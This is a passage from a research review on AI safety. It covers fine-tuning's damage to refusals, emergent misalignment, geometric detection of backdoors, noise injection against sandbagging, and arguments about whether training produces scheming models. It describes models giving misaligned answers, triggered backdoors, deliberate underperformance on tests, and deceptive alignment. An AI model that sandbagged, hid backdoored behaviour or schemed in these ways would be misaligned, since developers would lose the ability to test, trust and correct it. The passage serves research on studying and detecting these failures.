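They tested it on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B with seven datasets. A third model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original Qwen scored 1.24 and the original Llama 1.11.

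| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School math (GSM8K), random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
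| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the first three. But a person could have identified those datasets by reading them. (The bad-advice datasets come from research on emergent misalignment, the subject of the next section.) Alpaca Top 100 is a harder test because it consists of ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had singled out as damaging to refusals. The Overlap Score did not clearly separate it from the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression or the variety of the examples may explain this.

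A low Overlap Score may also be falsely reassuring. The paper reports much lower overlap for the harmless datasets, yet fine-tuning on math problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the level of the bad-advice datasets. With LoRA, the Overlap Score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama did no measurable damage, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that fine-tuning always makes a model more harmful.

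Since ΔW is the finished weight change, a developer can calculate the score before safety testing but only after training. By then, the developer can give the model the 520 requests instead.

Another problem is that the Overlap Score grows with the square of the weight change's size, ‖ΔW‖. Springer and colleagues neither divided by this size nor reported it, so the risky datasets may have scored higher because fine-tuning on them moved the weights further, not because it moved them in more sensitive directions. Comparing the Overlap Score with ‖ΔW‖² alone would show whether including the Fisher matrix improves prediction.

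### Forecasts made before training

Some predictors need only the data and the original model. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues tested whether refusals are more fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 5,000 examples that were either similar or dissimilar to Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. The model gave harmful answers to 44.7 percent of test requests when the safety data were similar and 39.7 percent when they were dissimilar. The largest gap in the study was 10.3 points. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much, since training on all of the roughly 7,800 available examples lowered the rate to 32.3 percent.

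Wang and colleagues score each training example using the weight change that one training step on it would cause, scaled to length 1. The score is how far this change points in the danger direction minus how far it points towards a copy of the model with extra safety training. To test the score, they formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. With Qwen3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the five models complied with 71, 29, 10, 7 and 3 percent of harmful requests.

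Dividing by length was essential. Without it, the results for the five groups were 13, 32, 41, 17 and 1 percent, because examples with short answers got high scores whether or not they did much damage. The Overlap Score does not divide by length.

The next table compares predictors across three models and two datasets. The gap is the difference in compliance between the riskiest and safest groups. The last column counts the cases in which compliance was never higher in a safer group than in a riskier one.

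| Predictor | Average gap (points) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Direction score, danger direction from BeaverTails | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Direction score, danger direction from Aegis | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Safety rating of the text by a reward model | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |

The BeaverTails and Aegis datasets include harmful answers. On Aegis, the direction score separated the extremes only slightly better than a reward model that rates the text without using the loss landscape. The direction score was better at ordering the groups in between. Similarity of internal representations gave inconsistent results, with a gap of 83 points for Qwen3-8B on Dolly and none for Llama 2.

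Scores from Qwen3-8B also put the groups in the right order for the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions, where compliance fell from 55 to 7 percent and from 29 to 2 percent, respectively. These forecasts were made before the larger models were fine-tuned, and those models are the largest in any of these studies. The forecasts use gradients and directions but not curvature.

The method requires someone to first train the harmful and safe copies that define the directions. It also works much worse when the gradients come from a point where refusals are insensitive to those directions. Using gradients from such a point lowered compliance in the riskiest group from 71 to 38 percent.

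Most of these tests used LoRA, and screening may protect less when fine-tuning changes all the weights. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier gradient-based method rated least harmful. The model still complied with 53 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76 percent after training on random examples.

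## Why narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model to do one harmful thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A geometric explanation is that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to misbehave on only one subject, and that the broad solution fits the narrow data better when noise is added. Measurements on models trained to give bad medical advice support this explanation. But researchers made these measurements after seeing the behavior, and part of the result follows from how they trained the model to misbehave on only one subject.

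### From insecure code to harmful opinions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks.

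The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. In some answers it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

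The broad misalignment disappeared when the training code was secure or when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. It also differs from a loss of refusals, because models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

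In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training doesn't teach only the narrow task. In 2025, they had released results from a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when just a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The broad misalignment disappeared completely at a ratio of 1 part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice, where the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

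They therefore changed the training objective to

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They computed the second term on good and bad answers to questions in areas such as finance, so any change in the probabilities of those answers raised the total. The best model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and ordinary training misses it.

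With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed fine on the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. For their comparisons, they used penalties strong enough to prevent this.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the data used to compute it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the KL divergence on the harmful training examples themselves. This also prevented broad misalignment, but it blocked the narrow behavior too, because the penalty opposed the change that training on those examples produces. They got their best results by mixing in ordinary examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned models do. This suggests that Soligo and colleagues' failure with mixed data depended partly on which examples they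 added.

### Measuring efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal activity, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. All three acted on one middle layer of a 48-layer model.

Efficiency here means reaching a low loss with a small change. The researchers scaled each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

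To measure stability, they replaced each learned vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one in all three forms. The general solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text, for a change of a given size.

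One possible reason for the difference in loss is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions before misbehaving, and its rare misses add a lot to the loss. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95 percent of medical questions but only 0.01 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.33, while a model that gives every bad answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, even though it is less confident on most questions. However, language models recognize medical questions easily, so it is unclear whether such misses are common enough to matter.

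### Is the narrow solution a minimum?

The general solution's lower medical loss is weak evidence because its training minimized only that loss, while the narrow solution's training minimized that loss plus a penalty. If both runs reached the best point for their own objective, the general solution's medical loss could not be higher than the narrow solution's. The difference in size between the two solutions is more informative because the set-up doesn't guarantee it.

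The stability result may partly follow from the efficiency result. If y has the same length as x, which keeps the length of x′ constant, then the noise grows with the size of the learned change. A narrow solution twice as large as the general one moves twice as far at the same ε, and in a parabola-shaped valley that alone would raise the loss four times as much. Adding noise of the same absolute size to both solutions would show how much of the difference in stability remains.

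In a further test, Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model drifted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. This shows that the narrow solution is not stable under ordinary training, but it doesn't show that training settled in the wider of two minima.

A model with one weight, w, illustrates the difference. Let the training loss be (w − 1)²/2 and the penalty 9w²/2. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.1, where the training loss still has a slope of −0.9. If the penalty is removed, further training moves w to 1, the only minimum of the training loss. The narrow medical model could likewise be at a point where the training loss still slopes downward and only the penalty kept the weights from moving further.

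The drift also suggests that a high loss barrier is unlikely to surround the narrow solution, since training mostly moves downhill. But the route between the two solutions may be curved, and the straight line between them could still cross a barrier. Measuring the medical loss at a few points on that line would be enough to check, but no published measurement seems to exist. For LoRA, it would be best to interpolate between the models' complete weight changes, because interpolating the two thin matrices separately could create a barrier that reflects only how each model happens to factor its change.

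These measurements explained the behavior after it had been observed. The 2026 paper reports that experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues say that they had not validated their metrics for prediction and that the metrics lack a strong theoretical grounding. The Overlap Score, too, can only be computed after fine-tuning, because it requires the finished weight change.

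### Looking for better-aligned solutions without a penalty

If several minima fit the harmful data equally well, some training runs might reach one with less broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a minimum by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score.

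The largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but it shrank to about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the runs reached one minimum or several that all produce broad misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with the existence of a narrow solution. They counted a better-aligned run only if its training loss was lower, and Soligo and colleagues' narrow solutions had a higher loss. Changing the learning-rate schedule is also a mild intervention, and the loss curves from different schedules ended up similar. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring sharpness to future work.

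Changing the fine-tuning method makes a larger difference. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, once with a rank-32 LoRA and once by updating all the weights. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3 percent of the time, with no penalty on other subjects. In a series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. A broad solution may therefore be easier than a narrow one only when the method limits how the weights can change.

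That account is incomplete, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of answers misaligned. The low-rank effect also did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The model fully fine-tuned on insecure code may have learned that task only weakly, since it produced insecure code 9.9 percent of the time by the researchers' measure.

If the efficiency argument is right that broad misalignment arises because it needs a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment, penalizing large changes should make it more common. Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty, at several strengths, to full fine-tuning on insecure code. Broad misalignment stayed between 0.1 and 1.1 percent, while the rate of insecure code eventually fell to zero as the penalty increased. This counts against a simple version of the argument, but they did only one run per setting and used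 a different dataset from Soligo and colleagues.

### Steep directions and the first training step

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B follows curved directions in the loss landscape, not flat ones. Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes of three broadly misaligned models and measured how a behavioral loss rose along them in the original model. Their total curvature was about seven times that of eight random directions. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does along any ordinary curved direction, and not with the fourth power. Flat directions, along which the loss barely changes, therefore don't seem to explain why misalignment spreads so easily in this model.

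High curvature is consistent with the efficiency result. A small step in a steep direction changes the model's behavior a lot, so training can fit new data without moving the weights far. The stability test instead measured how the medical loss responds to noise after fine-tuning.

Nadaf also tried to forecast the effect of training from its first step. For each of 75 groups of test prompts, Nadaf estimated how far the first step on insecure code would shift the model's preference towards a misaligned answer. These estimates correlated at about 0.8 with the shifts measured later, up to 375 steps into training.

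The method succeeds here mostly because answers to some prompts shift more easily than others, whatever the training data. It can therefore forecast which prompts will shift most, but not which dataset is dangerous. A first step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. After training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

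### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how much earlier experiments had shown. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Broad misalignment appeared in the first phase, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

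The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make a realigned model misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce a geometric warning sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights when misalignment appears. They saw such turns, but the turns did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior.

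Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect, so the dispute is mainly about recovery and warning signs. Response length is unlikely to explain the difference between narrow and general solutions, because both came from training on the same bad medical advice. But when the good and bad examples differ in form, such as in length, that difference is a reason to doubt any claim about how permanent or fragile misalignment is.

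The reported rates of misalignment are hard to compare. As Nadaf notes, GPT-4o's rate was 20 percent on the eight selected questions but 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets with over 3,000 questions about eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same training prompts showed almost no increase in misbehavior, which suggests that the effect isn't just a product of fine-tuning or leading questions.

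### Rival explanations

Other explanations concern how a model represents concepts, rather than the loss landscape. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Strengthening one feature then also strengthens its neighbors. In several models with up to 27 billion weights, the features active in misalignment-inducing data were closer to harmful features than the features active in other data were. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features cut misalignment by 34.5 percent, much more than removing random examples did.

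A related explanation is that fine-tuning activates a villainous character the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grew stronger during harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

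In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

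The distances can be measured without fine-tuning, so predicting from them is closer to a real forecast than the efficiency measurements are. However, the correlation looks somewhat stronger than it is because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to answer harmfully.

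Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets but kept their content, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Training on the rewritten datasets reduced broad misalignment by about half on average. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different datasets share nearly the same misalignment direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues found a shared direction only among models trained on advice or ordinary chat. When they removed the insecure-code model's direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

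These explanations can overlap. A general solution might be efficient because harmful features lie close together, so that a small change strengthens all of them. Researchers could use the rewritten datasets to test the efficiency explanation separately. If efficiency determines how far misalignment spreads, the general solution's efficiency advantage over the narrow one should shrink whenever rewriting the data reduces broad misalignment. If the advantage stays the same, similarity between the training data and the test prompts is the better explanation.

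The eight behaviors that Domingues and colleagues measured could help distinguish the other two accounts. If the cause is a single villainous character, most of the behaviors should increase together, whatever the training data, whereas overlapping features should mainly increase the behaviors whose features lie nearest to the data. A stricter test of any of these accounts would be to rank new datasets by how much broad misalignment it predicts, and to publish the ranking before anyone fine-tunes a model on them.

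## Can geometry reveal behavior that testing has not shown?

A model can pass every test its developers run and still behave badly on inputs they never tried. Measuring the loss landscape on ordinary data can't, in general, reveal this behavior, because the weights responsible for it may not affect the loss on that data. Geometric methods have been better at flagging unusual inputs as they arrive. They have also detected, less reliably, some models that were underperforming on purpose.

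The simplest hidden behavior is a backdoor, in which the model acts normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a deceptive model and a genuinely aligned one would act identically during training, so nobody could tell them apart by their behavior at that stage.

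### The alignment case for singular learning theory

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually detect backdoors and scheming. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why geometry might help. The training data shape the loss landscape, the landscape steers training towards a particular solution, and the algorithm inside that solution determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Most alignment methods change the training data, so they control the algorithm only indirectly.

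If the loss landscape reflects the algorithm a model has learned, researchers could try to infer the algorithm from the landscape. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input. Its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss, so the landscape is flat in those directions. This flatness correctly shows that the model isn't using the unit.

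Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use the free energy formula to explain how misalignment could arise. With limited data, the formula can favor a simple solution over a complex one with a lower loss. If the simple solution is a shortcut that usually satisfies the developers' specification, and the complex one is what they intended, training could settle on the shortcut, even though enough data would favor the intended behavior.

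In an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, small transformers first approached a solution with a lower local learning coefficient, then moved to a more complex one with a lower loss. The simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

The best experimental support for the argument is Wang and Murfet's parentheses task, where changing the LLCs of two rules changed how many new models learned each rule. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules beforehand and had test strings on which the rules gave different answers. Someone auditing a model for unknown behavior doesn't know the rules in advance or have such strings.

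### A weight that only a trigger uses

Hoogland's unused relu unit also illustrates the main objection. A unit that outputs zero on all the available data might serve no purpose, or it might respond to a trigger that the data don't contain. In both cases, the landscape is flat in the unit's outgoing weights.

A model with two weights, a and b, gives an exact example. Its output is ax + bt, where x is an ordinary input and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the available data, x and the correct answer are always 1 and t is always 0, so the loss is (a − 1)²/2, which doesn't depend on b.

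On the available data, a harmless model with a = 1 and b = 0 and a backdoored model with a = 1 and b = −2 both have zero loss, curvatures of 1 and 0, and an LLC of one half. The trigger leaves the harmless model's output at 1 but flips the backdoored model's to −1. The two models also share the same low-loss region, which for a loss limit of 0.005 is every point with a between 0.9 and 1.1, whatever b is. More precise measurement wouldn't distinguish them, because both lie in one valley that has the same shape along its whole length.

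Adding triggered inputs to the data would make b affect the loss, but that requires knowing the trigger. Anyone who knows it can run the model once on a triggered input and see whether the output is 1 or −1. The curvature would be less informative than this test because it is the same for both models on triggered inputs.

Susceptibilities don't avoid the problem, because computing them requires examples of the new data. So does computing the higher-order terms that Hoogland hopes can extend them to large changes in the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves quote Watanabe's warning that, in models of this kind, checking the parameters can't establish whether a model has learned what its designer intended.

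In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that backdoors in real networks should lie mostly in flat directions too. A backdoor that relied on steep directions would disturb the model's ordinary outputs, and standard tests would probably catch it. They confirmed this in a toy model but note that flat and steep directions don't separate completely in practice.

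That leaves some room for detection, though the evidence on curvature is mixed. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a 2020 argument that backdoors produce unusually large Hessian eigenvalues, and a 2022 study that avoided this by editing backdoors directly into the weights, which made the eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. In the paper's own test on a simple digit classifier, poisoning the training data barely raised the largest curvature with respect to the weights, but raised the curvature with respect to the input much more.

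*Assimilation Matters* (2025) also examines how the loss changes with the input, focusing on features that act like triggers in models that match images with text. The loss formed a smooth bowl around these features in backdoored models but was irregular in benign ones. However, benign models also had features that acted like natural backdoors, which could cause false alarms.

### Does hidden behavior take up room?

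One reply to the objection is that few weights in real networks are as idle as b. If a hidden behavior uses weights that ordinary behavior also needs, it may restrict the values those weights can take and shrink the region where loss on ordinary data is low.

Hidden behavior affects the shape of the loss landscape only if it changes how strongly the ordinary outputs respond to the weights. Sharing weights with ordinary behavior isn't enough. In a model whose output is linear in its weights, for example, the squared-error landscape has the same shape around every exact solution, however many weights the two behaviors share.

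Geometry can reveal behavior that testing has not shown in the network w₂·relu(w₁x) from the section on sharpness, whose largest curvature is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). If a trigger made the network output w₁ directly, a triggered output of 10 would require the sharper setting. But a harmless network can reach the same setting through rescaling alone, so its sharpness isn't evidence of a trigger.

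The main evidence that geometry can reveal untested behavior is the poisoned image classifier, which had a smaller volume than an unpoisoned one even when measured on training images that it classified normally. Scherlis and Belrose consider this the best test of their estimator as a practical tool. But the poisoned network also did worse on ordinary test images, so a standard test would have exposed it. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would presumably restrict the weights much less.

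A backdoor's effect on volume could be too small to measure. For Pythia 31M, the estimated volume was one part in 10^360,000,000. If a backdoor took 10,000 bits to specify, it would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10^3,000, which would change the exponent by less than one part in 100,000. Detecting this change would require a very precise estimator or an almost identical clean model for comparison.

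Another reply is that geometry can show how stable a known trait is. The studies of refusals partly support this, but their measurements start from a collection of harmful requests or answers. Measurements like these could help a developer judge whether a known backdoor would survive further training, but they can't find an unknown one.

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Keenan and colleagues check each new input as the model receives it, so they don't need to know the trigger. As with the loss kernel, they sample nearby weights and measure how closely the loss on the new input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. They use the original model's answer as the label for the new input. A high correlation suggests that the input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, so they flag inputs with a low correlation.

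The two-weight model shows why this can work. Suppose the sampling typically moves a by 0.1 and b further, by 0.3, because the trusted data don't constrain b. The loss on the trusted data then has a correlation of 1 with the loss on an ordinary input with x = 2, but only 0.1 with the loss on a triggered input. The harmless model gives the same correlations, so an alarm means only that an input depends on weights the trusted data don't use, not that the model will do anything wrong.

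Their experiments support this, because the method also picked out images from an unfamiliar source. For backdoors, they tested image classifiers with seven kinds of trigger across four datasets. They used a score that is 0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect defense. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When only 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They set the alarm threshold at whatever value gave the best score, which a real defender couldn't do.

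The results were stronger for language models with two and eight billion weights. A random triggered prompt looked more anomalous than a random clean one at least 98 percent of the time in every test. This held even for a model trained to hide the trigger's effect on its internal activity, a tactic that weakened the competing detectors.

False alarms could still far outnumber real detections if triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could accept a false-alarm rate of, for example, 5 percent. If 100 of a million prompts contained a trigger, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. They propose first screening prompts with a monitor that uses less compute, then applying this method only to the flagged prompts.

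Scheming poses a different difficulty. The method needs examples on which the defender trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it. A deceptive model would behave well on those examples because of its hidden goal, so the same mechanism might operate on trusted and new inputs, and nothing would look anomalous. But unlike b, the weights behind that goal would then affect ordinary outputs and might leave a trace in the landscape. Keenan and colleagues used backdoors because researchers can't reliably obtain models that became deceptive on their own.

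### Adding noise to expose deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for instance to make a model seem less dangerous than it is. The objection about unused weights largely doesn't apply here, because the hidden behavior operates during the test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, suggested that random noise in the weights would sometimes disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability, so a sandbagging model's score would go up.

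For each model, the researchers tried five random noise patterns at a range of strengths and divided the best score by the score without noise. They tested models prompted to fail and "password-locked" models, which were fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. They also tested Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, in a setting where its input stated that good math results would prevent its deployment. It solved two thirds of 30 math problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved all 30.

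A simple classifier based on these ratios identified sandbagging with 96 percent accuracy in models it was not trained on. A year later, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported a much weaker effect from a similar test on two password-locked models with 70 billion weights.

| Models | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|
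| Tice and colleagues: instructed to fail | 1.00–1.14 | 1.18–10.3 |
| Tice and colleagues: password-locked | 1.00–1.01 | 3.1–5.0 |
| Tice and colleagues: Mistral Large | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| Taylor and colleagues: password-locked, average | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Taylor and colleagues found that the ratio was higher on average when their models were underperforming, but the two sets of results overlapped heavily. They conclude that the method is unreliable and can't distinguish sandbagging from an innocent failure to get the best out of a model. Both groups applied low-rank noise to their password-locked models, so the type of noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

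Some of the largest ratios from Tice and colleagues may also overstate how much ability the noise uncovered. A ratio of 10.3 requires an original score below 10 percent, but guessing among four options gets about 25 percent. Noise that only made the answers random would therefore raise such a score at least 2.5-fold. The math problems are better evidence because they require a worked answer. On those problems, the ratios for sandbagging models ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

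Ordinary models can also improve with noise, so a modest rise is weak evidence of sandbagging. In the earlier experiments on random weight changes, the best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B had a ratio of 1.15 on a number puzzle.

### How likely is training to find a deceptive model?

Even if geometry can't identify a deceptive model, it might help estimate how often training would produce one. Hubinger considers two possibilities. The result may depend heavily on the path training takes, as it seems to for the BERT models that learned different rules from the same data. Or training may reliably find the simplest solution that fits. He leans slightly towards the second, citing Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient training and random sampling favor similar functions. On that view, deceptive models are likely if they fill a large share of weight space. The experiments on basin volume only partly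 support his premise, since gradient training and random sampling gave quite different results when data were scarce.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that much of the case for expecting deception rests on some version of a counting argument. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that fit the training data, so training seems more likely to find one. A related argument is that schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith finds that discussions of simplicity are often too vague about what the word means, and he thinks the advantage from simpler goals is probably small.

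In a 2024 reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope show that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them fail on other sums, but the network still generalized. Counting the functions that fit the data is therefore a bad way to predict which one training will produce.

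Researchers have also trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53 percent on a two-class test, compared with 98.5 percent for ordinarily trained networks. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in weight space, yet ordinary training did not find them. The volume hypothesis would explain this if each bad solution fills very little of the space.

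This evidence is stronger against the counting method than against the conclusion. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, but a schemer would pass them for as long as that served its goal. Neural networks' success on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence about how common schemers would be.

The volume argument depends on the total weight space that schemers fill, which may not depend on the number of possible goals. Suppose every extra bit needed to describe a model halves its volume. Suppose also that the intended behavior takes k bits, and that a schemer takes s bits for the machinery of scheming plus g bits to specify which of 2^g goals it has. Each schemer then has a volume of 2^−(s+g), and all of them together have a volume of 2^−s. The odds of a schemer over the intended behavior are 2^(k−s) to 1, however many goals there are. If k is 50, schemers are about 1,000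 times more likely when s is 40 and about 1,000 times less likely when s is 60.

Belrose and Pope say that, in an efficient description language, "simple" is just another word for "likely". They expect scheming to take many bits to specify in a neural network, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with the input. A schemer would have to change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. Backdoored models show that networks can learn abrupt changes when the training data reward them. We don't know how many bits such a change would take without that reward, and existing volume estimates are too imprecise to answer the question.
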